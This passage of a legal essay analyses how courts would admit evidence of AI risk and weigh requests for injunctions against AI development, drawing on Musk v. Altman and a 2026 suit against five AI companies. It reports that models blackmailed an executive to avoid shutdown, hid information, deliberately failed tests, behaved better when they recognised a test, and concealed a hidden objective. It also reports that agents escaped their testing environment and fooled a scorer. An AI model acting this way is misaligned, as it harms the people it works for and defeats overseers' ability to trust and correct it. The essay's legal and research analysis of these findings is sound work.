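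The developer controls most of what the expert needs. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack and closed it to researchers, according to Forlini. That may be a sensible safety measure, but it prevents outsiders from testing the company's explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. An American plaintiff could seek similar access in discovery. Parties must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a developer that destroyed such a model could face penalties.

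Rerunning a model could also show how it behaves in situations that have not yet arisen. That might help a plaintiff alleging hidden misalignment prove general causation, by showing that a model can deceive its evaluators. But specific causation requires an injury traceable to the model, and this plaintiff has neither an injury nor a log of a harmful act.

Before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, a critic could say only that OpenAI's agents might deceive the systems checking them and leave a test. Now the attorney general can allege that they did, and can point to particular agents on particular days. But the attack doesn't prove the broader claim of hidden misalignment. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and get a good result, which doesn't establish that the same models have lasting aims they would pursue after release. If a released model did cause harm years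 later, the plaintiff would still have to show that the harm came from such an aim rather than from a bad instruction or an ordinary mistake.

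## What judges admit as evidence of AI risk

A plaintiff who blames an injury on a model's hidden aims needs evidence of those aims that a judge will admit. Researchers and executives produced most of the best-known material on AI risk for other purposes, in safety tests, surveys and interviews. Judges apply two main requirements to such material. Evidence must be relevant, meaning it bears on something the court has to decide. An expert's opinion must also be reliable, meaning a sound method produced it.

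A judge may keep an argument about human extinction from a jury because the judge thinks it is bad science, or only because the case is about something else. News reports often don't distinguish between these reasons.

### Relevance and reliability

Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for relevance. Evidence meets it by making a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. But Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Testimony about extinction is an obvious candidate for exclusion, because jurors who hear that a company may kill their children might want to punish it regardless of the questions on the verdict form.

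Under Rule 702, a party calling a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts, and comes from a reliable method that the expert applied reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), an earlier stage of the morning-sickness case, the Supreme Court told judges to consider several factors, none of them decisive alone: whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and how widely experts accept it.

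The Court added that expert evidence, however good, must fit the question. An astronomer who knows the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether somebody was likely to behave irrationally that night.

When deciding whether to admit expert testimony, judges apply the "more likely than not" standard to the soundness of the expert's method, so an expert with a sound method may testify about a risk whose probability is well below 50%.

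In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The mice developed a different cancer, and Joiner was an adult with much less exposure. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". The Court also held that appeals courts must defer to trial judges on such rulings. Two trial judges could therefore rule in opposite ways on the same AI expert, and both rulings could survive an appeal.

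California's counterpart is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which governs *Raine* and the other chatbot suits in that state's courts. Under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude an expert's opinion if the expert could not reasonably rely on the material behind it, if the material doesn't support the reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. In that case, a small maker of dental implants sued the university over a clinical trial, claiming lost profits. The company had earned about $100,000 in 1998, but its expert put the loss at between $200 million and more than $1 billion. He compared the company with the industry's six largest firms and let its market share depend on how innovative the jury thought it was. California's Supreme Court held that the trial judge had properly excluded his testimony.

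California also has an older rule, from *People v. Kelly* (1976), that a new scientific technique must be generally accepted by experts in its field. A new method for reading a model's aims from its internal workings might have to satisfy both rules.

### *Musk v. Altman*

The most direct American ruling on expert testimony about extinction from AI came in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His AI expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied the field for nearly fifty years.

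OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell. In its motion, the company called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The article also notes that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

At a hearing on March 13, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably allow Russell to testify, Local News Matters reported. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least bar his views on existential risk. The lawyer said that Russell put the risk at 1% to 3% a year for ten years, or 10% to 26% in total, and argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that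 a risk existed. The judge agreed to reconsider the point.

She ruled on March 25, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had offered four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment in understanding and controlling AI, it carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society.
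- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at most tasks, despite the risks.
- If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic.

Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first three and excluded the fourth.

On April 30, during the trial, OpenAI objected to a slide about catastrophic risk that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted to use with Russell. Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She answered that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to the Associated Press account in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). She added that such a trial might take place "one day in a federal court in this country"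 and remarked that Musk was building a company in the same business despite these risks.

On May 4, Russell told the jury about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and users whose attachment to a chatbot ends in psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He said that whichever company built AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he also covered cyberattacks and misalignment, and described a tension between pursuing AGI and keeping it safe. Nobody had asked him to assess OpenAI's own safety policies. Musk paid him $5,000 an hour, about $250,000 in all.

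The jury heard about extinction anyway, because Musk said several times on the stand that AI could kill everyone. He cited this fear to help explain why he had co-founded OpenAI. A witness can describe a belief to explain his actions, and the jury need not decide whether the belief is true. An expert who gives the same warning, however, is asking the jury to accept it.

On May 18 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The deadline was three years, and she said substantial evidence supported the finding, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide the allegations themselves,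 The Decoder (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

### Why the judge excluded the extinction testimony

The grounds for the bar differed between March and April. In March, OpenAI argued that Russell's opinions were irrelevant because he had not examined its safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument because she thought AI's power and risks bore directly on Musk's theory that OpenAI had put profit ahead of its charitable commitments.

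She excluded the fourth opinion for two other reasons. First, Russell had cited other people's probabilities of extinction, which Musk confirmed Russell did not adopt as his own, and an expert may not merely relay what others have said outside court. Second, under Rule 403, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

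Both reasons concern the borrowed numbers, so Molo's reading of the order was fair. The judge rejected it on April 30 on grounds of relevance. The trial was about a charitable trust, and she did not want a debate about AI safety to take it over.

Calling such figures "unsupported" criticizes their reliability, but Gonzalez Rogers never considered whether an expert could support them, because nobody offered to. She found Russell qualified to discuss AI's risks. A developer in a later case can fairly cite her ruling against an expert who repeats other people's estimates. But the ruling is weak authority for the broader claim that arguments about extinction are unreliable, and it doesn't bind other courts because she is a trial judge. The reason she gave on April 30 would not apply in a suit about whether an AI system endangers people.

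Another part of the March order suggests what Russell's side might have done differently. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. OpenAI called the method unreliable. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the question was not whether she agreed with Wazzan, and found that he had adequately explained the estimate, starting from Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding. Nobody can check this estimate by experiment either, but Wazzan presented it as his own and explained his reasoning, so OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine him on it.

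An expert on extinction could try the same thing by adopting a probability, dividing it into steps and giving evidence for each. That would answer the hearsay objection. The *Joiner* objection would remain and would be much harder to answer for superhuman AI than for a company's early funding.

### How different kinds of evidence would fare

The table runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest proof of what an AI system does or will do.

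| Evidence | What it proves most easily | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incident logs | What the system did | Missing or false entries |
| Internal documents | What the company knew | Remarks out of context |
| Controlled experiments | What a model does in a set situation | Distance from real use |
| System cards | What the developer had measured | Summaries of artificial tests |
| Expert surveys | What specialists believe | No record of accuracy |
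| Personal probabilities | What one person believes | No method to examine |
| Theoretical argument | How a disaster could happen | No measured link to this system |

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers to prove that what it says is true. Judges usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a statement, so the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) that a location marker Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's messages and an agent's commands recorded in logs are not hearsay, although the plaintiff must still show that the system recorded them accurately.

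An agent's explanation of its own behaviour deserves less trust than the record of its commands. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. If a transcript contains a model's plan to deceive its testers, it is therefore good evidence that the model produced that plan, but the lack of a plan in the transcript is poor evidence that the model had none.

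A plaintiff may also offer evidence of accidents that happened to other people. Courts generally admit such evidence if the other accident is substantially similar to the one in dispute, and they require less similarity when the plaintiff offers it only to show that the defendant knew of a danger. The break-in at Hugging Face would easily meet that looser standard in a later suit over an escaped OpenAI agent. It would be weaker evidence of a defect in a different model with different safeguards.

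Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use a company's repairs after an accident to prove negligence. A court may admit them for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. Many federal courts don't apply the rule to a company's investigation of what went wrong. OpenAI's decision to improve its isolation after the July attack may therefore be inadmissible to prove negligence, but its account of how the agents got out could be admissible.

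Internal documents are often more persuasive than expert evidence. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal in discovery, and jurors saw a 2017 entry in which he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that such entries expressed frustration and were not a plan. An AI safety case might depend on a similar record, such as an engineer's message that a test machine still had a route to the internet. Russell's general account of the race to build AGI was not tied to a particular decision at OpenAI in this way.

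A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A plaintiff can use it as evidence against the developer. The developer can't prove that the model was safe just by giving the jury the card, because the card is hearsay when the developer offers it. The developer would usually have to call the people who ran the tests to testify, and the plaintiff could then ask them about the tests they left out.

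### Two experiments on misbehaving models

Experiments on AI models do well on several of the *Daubert* factors. Researchers can run the same test hundreds of times, count the failures and publish the transcripts, so another laboratory can check the result. When the Ninth Circuit reconsidered *Daubert* in 1995, it also gave weight to whether experts had done their research before the lawsuit and independently of it, as is the case for most published work on deceptive models.

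In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave 16 leading models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one version, the instructions told the model to promote American competitiveness. The model then read messages revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Over 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never attempted blackmail.

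An expert could reliably report those rates, but to conclude that a model endangers real executives, a court would have to accept that real offices sometimes give the model the same motive and opportunity for blackmail, and that it would act the same way with a real inbox as it did with the invented one. If one deployment in 100,000 presents such a situation, even a 96% rate means fewer than one attempt per 100,000 deployments. The researchers knew of no such blackmail in real use. They also warned that they had placed the key facts close together, which may have made blackmail seem the obvious next step.

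A judge might well compare tests of an AI model to the infant mouse studies in *Joiner*. The gap between the test and the facts of the case is narrower here in one respect, because a researcher can test the same model the defendant sells, while Joiner's experts had to reason from one species to another. The test situation is still artificial, but a plaintiff could narrow the gap further by having an expert build the test from the injured company's own e-mails and settings.

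The second experiment, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), compared models before and after extra training. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, counted covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user or deliberately failing a test. They then trained the models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for its o4-mini.

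Someone injured by a similar model without that training could offer the result as evidence of a safer design, since both versions of o3 faced the same tests. The court would still have to accept that the improvement carries over to ordinary work. That is uncertain, partly because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and that the training made the models express it more often. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

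### When a model recognises a test

Lynch and colleagues found a large difference of the same kind. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real or a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test.

A developer that relies on good test results has to worry that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of those, but in 5% of the tests it takes for real work. The developer will measure an overall rate of 1.08%. If the model treats all its real work as real, the rate in actual use will be 5%, more than four times as high.

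The plaintiff has the opposite problem, because a model may treat a far-fetched scenario as fiction and behave badly because the story seems to call for it. A developer could argue that the model would never do the same to a real customer. The model's written reasoning about whether the scenario was real doesn't settle the matter, since it may not describe what drove the model's behaviour.

Doubt about test results weakens the case of whichever side has the burden of proof. That is usually the plaintiff, but under California's rule on defective design the developer may have to justify its design, and would need test results that a jury could trust. In a negligence case, a developer can defend itself with tests that turned out to be wrong if they were reasonable at the time. That defence is weaker if the developer's own staff had reported that the model was recognising the tests.

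A better test would use records of real work and harmless copies of the tools, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Researchers can also look for a hidden aim inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found it, but the fourth, which had neither the model's weights nor its training data, did not.

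That result helps a plaintiff who wants access to the weights in discovery, but it offers little support to an expert who wants to tell a jury that a commercial model has a hidden goal. Four teams are too few to establish an error rate, and all of them examined a model that did have a hidden goal. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how often the same methods would report a hidden goal in a model that has none, which a judge applying *Daubert* would want to know.

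### Surveys, personal probabilities and theory

In the largest survey on extinction, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so a defence lawyer could use the inconsistency to challenge the survey.

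*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, reported that specialists in AI risk gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people who had predicted political and economic events unusually well, was 0.38%. The two groups still differed by a factor of about eight after months of exchanging arguments.

Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, so nobody can calculate the method's error rate. If an expert offers the survey's 5% as the probability of extinction, a judge could reasonably exclude it as speculative. The survey is much better evidence of what researchers believed in 2023. Courts have long admitted surveys to show what people think, as in trademark disputes over whether shoppers confuse two brands. The beliefs of 2,778 specialists are relevant to whether a reasonable developer would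 have foreseen a loss of control, even if their estimates are inaccurate.

One expert's personal probability is harder to admit, unless the expert can explain it, as Wazzan did. Long experience can be enough for some opinions. Gonzalez Rogers accepted Russell's experience, together with evidence of massive private investment, as a basis for his opinion about companies' incentives. Russell could observe those companies and their incentives because they already exist, but nobody has experience of AI that is far more capable than people.

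Courts may admit theoretical arguments more readily if they don't include a numerical estimate. An expert can teach jurors general principles and leave them to apply those principles. Russell could, for example, explain why a system with almost any goal might resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. That would help a jury understand an incident in which an agent disabled its monitor. Without such an incident, the argument shows how a disaster could happen, but the plaintiff still has no evidence that the defendant's system is likely to cause one.

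Judges apply these evidence rules less strictly when there is no jury. A judge who decides the facts alone has less reason to fear unfair prejudice, and the Ninth Circuit allows judges to consider hearsay when they rule on a preliminary injunction. The extinction testimony that Gonzalez Rogers kept from nine jurors might therefore be admissible before a judge deciding whether to halt a project, though it would carry no more weight as proof.

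### Warnings from the companies themselves

A plaintiff may not need an expert to introduce a high risk estimate if the defendant has already given one. Under Federal Rule 801(d)(2), an opposing party's own statement is not hearsay. The rule covers statements by people authorised to speak for a company, and by employees about their work while employed there. It doesn't require the speaker to have first-hand knowledge or a reliable method. Russell could not repeat industry leaders' estimates in *Musk v. Altman*, but a plaintiff suing Anthropic could offer Amodei's 25% estimate directly, and Anthropic could not object that it was hearsay or that he had no data. Anthropic could still ask the judge to exclude the estimate under Rule 403. California's rule on employees is narrower and generally covers only those with authority to speak for the company.

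Admissibility depends partly on who spoke and when. Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would probably bring about "the end of the world", in a remark quoted by The Decoder. He said it months before OpenAI existed, so it counts as his own statement in a suit against him personally, but the rule would not make it OpenAI's. In the March order, Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts about why he had left. She also excluded testimony that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article, because nobody who wrote the article would testify. She allowed questions to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, about an article Toner had co-written.

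In a suit against several companies, such as the one filed in November 2026, Amodei's estimate is an admission only by Anthropic. The plaintiff may still use it to help prove that the other companies had been warned, for example if Google's executives had read it, because a statement offered only to show that somebody heard it is not hearsay. The judge would tell the jury not to treat the estimate as proof against Google that the danger was real.

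Securities filings are harder for a company to dismiss as loose talk, because lawyers review them and investors can sue over false ones. For example, in its amended S-1 from November 2026, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based that conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

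A plaintiff could use that statement to prove notice, since Anthropic could hardly claim after November 2026 that nobody there had foreseen such an acceleration. But the statement contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and no example of a model causing one. Anthropic could also argue that its threshold was cautious and that meeting it early showed reasonable care.

Risk warnings in securities filings generally have the same limitation. Companies can be liable for leaving out an important risk, so their lawyers list unlikely ones too. A developer's warning to investors that its models "could" contribute to mass deaths supports a large figure for L, the size of the loss in the Hand formula. It gives no figure for P, the probability of the loss, because "could" covers a one-in-a-million chance as well as a one-in-ten chance.

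Amodei's 25% is an estimate of the chance that the future of AI goes very badly, which could happen without extinction and without any fault by Anthropic. To find that a particular model carried a particular risk, a jury would need the analysis behind the number, if there was any. The plaintiff could request that analysis in discovery and question Amodei about it under oath.

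## Asking a court to stop AI development

A plaintiff who expects AI to kill everyone needs an injunction, since damages would come too late. Because a trial can be years away, the plaintiff will probably also want a preliminary injunction, which the judge would have to grant before the plaintiff has proved the case.

### How likely the harm must be

In federal court, the plaintiff must meet the test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The Navy was training with sonar off southern California, and environmentalists argued that the sound injured whales and other marine mammals. A trial judge ordered the Navy to switch the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order, reasoning that a plaintiff with a strong legal case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair.

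The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient. Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged because, even if the plaintiffs had proved harm to marine mammals, the need for realistic training outweighed it.

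Under *Winter*, a plaintiff who convinces the judge that there is a 10% chance of extinction has shown a possible harm but not a likely one. Some courts are more flexible. In *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011), five states wanted shipping locks near Chicago closed to keep invasive carp out of the Great Lakes. The Seventh Circuit accepted a "non-trivial chance" of an invasion as a sufficient threat. It still refused to order the locks closed, because closing them would be costly and government agencies were already working to stop the fish.

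California's state judges weigh two factors when deciding whether to grant an injunction before trial. They consider how likely the plaintiff is to win, and how the harm the plaintiff would suffer while waiting for trial compares with the harm the injunction would do to the defendant. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), a school district had run out of money and planned to close its schools six weeks early. California's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to keep them open, and explained that the more a plaintiff shows on one factor, the less they need to show on the other. A large enough harm can therefore make up for a doubtful legal case, although the plaintiff must have at least some possibility of winning.

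### Posner's formula

Judge Richard Posner wrote this kind of balancing as a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. P × Hp is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and (1 − P) × Hd is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Posner compared his formula to Learned Hand's and said he was only clarifying the existing test. Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting to turning the law into mathematics.

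P is the chance of an accident in Hand's formula, but in Posner's it is the plaintiff's chance of winning the lawsuit. The two can be very different, because a plaintiff may be right that a system is dangerous and still have very little chance of winning if no law forbids what the developer is doing. The chance of a catastrophe belongs in Hp, which should be the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that it happens because the judge refused the order.

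An enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the formula, which says the plaintiff should get the order if P is greater than Hd / (Hp + Hd). Suppose a preliminary injunction would cost the developers $100 billion (Hd), and human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion (Hp), the figure used earlier with the Hand formula. The plaintiff should then get the order if P is greater than about 1 in 800,000.

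| Chance that refusing the order leads to extinction | Hp | Chance of winning the plaintiff needs |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | about 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 billion | about 56% |

A judge who did not discount the loss by its probability would grant the order to almost any plaintiff. Even a judge who put that probability at 1 in 10,000 would grant it to a plaintiff with a 2% chance of winning.

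The formula invites Pascal's mugging, since anyone could get an order by describing a bad enough catastrophe. It could also support contradictory orders, because whichever plaintiff named the larger number would win. One plaintiff could ask the judge to stop AI development on the grounds that AI will kill everyone, and another could ask the judge to forbid any slowdown on the grounds that only advanced AI can prevent a pandemic that will kill everyone.

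*Winter* requires the harm to be likely, which blocks such claims but also blocks a plaintiff who has solid evidence of a 30% chance of extinction. A better rule might require good evidence that the chance of harm exceeds some modest level before the judge considers how large the loss would be. The judge should also consider how the order would harm people outside the case, such as patients who would die waiting for medicines that a better model might have helped discover.

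An American judge has granted an order partly because the feared catastrophe was so large. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government wanted to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Judge Robert Warren thought that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He granted a preliminary injunction, although American courts almost never stop a publication in advance. But the government also had a respectable chance of winning, because the Atomic Energy Act restricted such information and allowed courts to enjoin its disclosure. The order achieved little, since other people published similar information within months and the government dropped the case.

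### Stopping a nuisance before it happens

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as clean water or safe streets. Under the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance, a court can stop an activity before it does any damage.

The best-known case is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company with permits from the state's environmental agency was burying toxic chemicals in trenches above an abandoned coal mine in a small Illinois village. At the 104-day trial, one of the village's experts testified that the chemicals could react with each other and explode, and another that the mine would collapse further and break open the ground around the trenches. The company's experts disagreed. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up everything buried there. It found that a substantial injury was "highly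 probable" and said that a court need not wait for the injury to happen.

Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought "highly probable" was too strict. If the possible harm is severe, he wrote, a lower probability should be enough. His rule would suit the extinction claim much better than the majority's, but the other justices decided the case without it. The village also had evidence that the extinction claim lacks. Its experts knew which chemicals were in the trenches, could test the soil and could study the mine. And the village objected to one badly chosen site, so the judge could grant the order without ruling on burying chemicals in general.

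### The farmer and the power company

A German court recently had to decide how small a threatened harm can be and still support a legal claim. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian town of Huaraz, below a glacial lake that flooded the town in 1941. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, arguing that climate change had made another flood more likely. One study had attributed 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE, so he asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of protecting the town from the lake, or about €17,000.

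The German Civil Code lets an owner act against a threatened interference with property. In May 2025, in *Lliuya v. RWE*, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that a large emitter could in principle be liable under that rule, even to someone on another continent, and could have to pay in proportion to its emissions. But Lliuya lost. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house in Huaraz within 30 years at about 1%, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. His lawyers objected that the experts had underestimated the danger of rockfalls into the lake above the city as the mountain thaws.

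In *Lliuya*, the chance of flood damage to the house was about 1 in 3,000 a year, and the court considered the potential damage minor. The court therefore did not decide how likely a devastating flood must be for the owner to have a right to protection, and a plaintiff who proved a 1% risk of extinction could distinguish the case. The harder problem is proving the 1% without a particular lake, slope and house to survey, as the experts in *Lliuya* had. Even if those experts had found a serious threat, the owner would still have had to prove how far emissions, including RWE's, had caused it, a question the court never reached.

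His modest request is also worth copying. He asked RWE to pay part of the cost of protection, not to shut its power stations. A hospital that had to defend its network against escaped AI agents could likewise ask developers to pay part of the cost, and the judge would not have to decide whether AI development should continue.

### The suit against five AI companies

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than the best they had on that date, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order would also stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing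 research into more capable ones.

The plaintiffs challenge five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- using AI systems to improve AI systems, or "recursive self-improvement";
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
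- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts stop any "unlawful" or "unfair" business practice. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and plaintiffs can often use the UCL to enforce a law that would not let them sue directly. Here they mainly invoke public nuisance law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they cite both past incidents and possible future harm to support the nuisance claim. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Those allegations closely follow the definition of a nuisance in California's Civil Code.

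California's appeals courts disagree about what makes a business practice unfair to the public. Some judges weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness. Others require it to go against a policy set out in a specific law. A third group asks whether it causes a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The nonprofits would do best under the first test, because a judge could count a small chance of an enormous loss as part of the harm. The second test would favor the companies, because it is hard to find a law that sets a policy against building superintelligence.

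To show the danger, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's 25% figure along with other statements from the companies' leaders and documents. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world is weaker evidence. He went on to promise "great companies" in the meantime, and even an earlier plaintiff against OpenAI conceded in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking.

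The plaintiffs cite incidents from 2026, including the Hugging Face attack and an agent's alleged access to an Australian government health database. Meta declined to comment on the suit. Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant and no ruling by November 13, and the case still appeared to be pending in early December.

### What the companies are likely to argue

Standing will probably be the first issue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Fear of extinction doesn't meet that requirement. The nonprofits say instead that they diverted resources from other work to respond to the dangers.

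That argument failed in the U.S. Supreme Court in the abortion drug case, but it has worked in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. California's Supreme Court held that this could count as lost money or property, provided the association was protecting its existing mission and did not count the cost of the lawsuit. The nonprofits therefore have a reasonable chance of establishing standing, but the companies can still dispute what caused the spending. If a group's staff spent October responding to AI agents that had hacked websites, the hacking caused the loss, not the attempt to build superintelligence.

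The companies will also call the danger speculative. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of real control problems but a much weaker case for the order they want. He objects that the complaint tends to treat a system that isn't fully understood as one that can't be controlled. People use aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict perfectly, because both can be tested and monitored.

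A judge could easily find that agents will break into more computers, but of the harms the plaintiffs might raise, this one least justifies a freeze. In its own suit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But a company can usually pay for a break-in afterwards, so the harm is often not irreparable. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of the incidents investigated by late September were not known to have caused real-world harm. Extinction is clearly irreparable, but a judge could not easily find it likely. The plaintiffs would do better to argue from a harm between these two, such as an agent disabling a hospital. That is easier to infer from past incidents than extinction, and it could cause deaths, which no payment would repair.

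The companies are also likely to raise a free speech defence. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law requiring developers to take reasonable care against discrimination by certain AI systems, arguing that developing a model is expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). Courts give less protection to software's function than to its expressive content. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the injunction targeted the program's function. An order against testing hacking agents on poorly isolated machines would be easy to defend on the same ground. But the nonprofits' order would also forbid a model that improved only at explaining history, so the companies could argue that the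 order restricts far more speech than safety requires.

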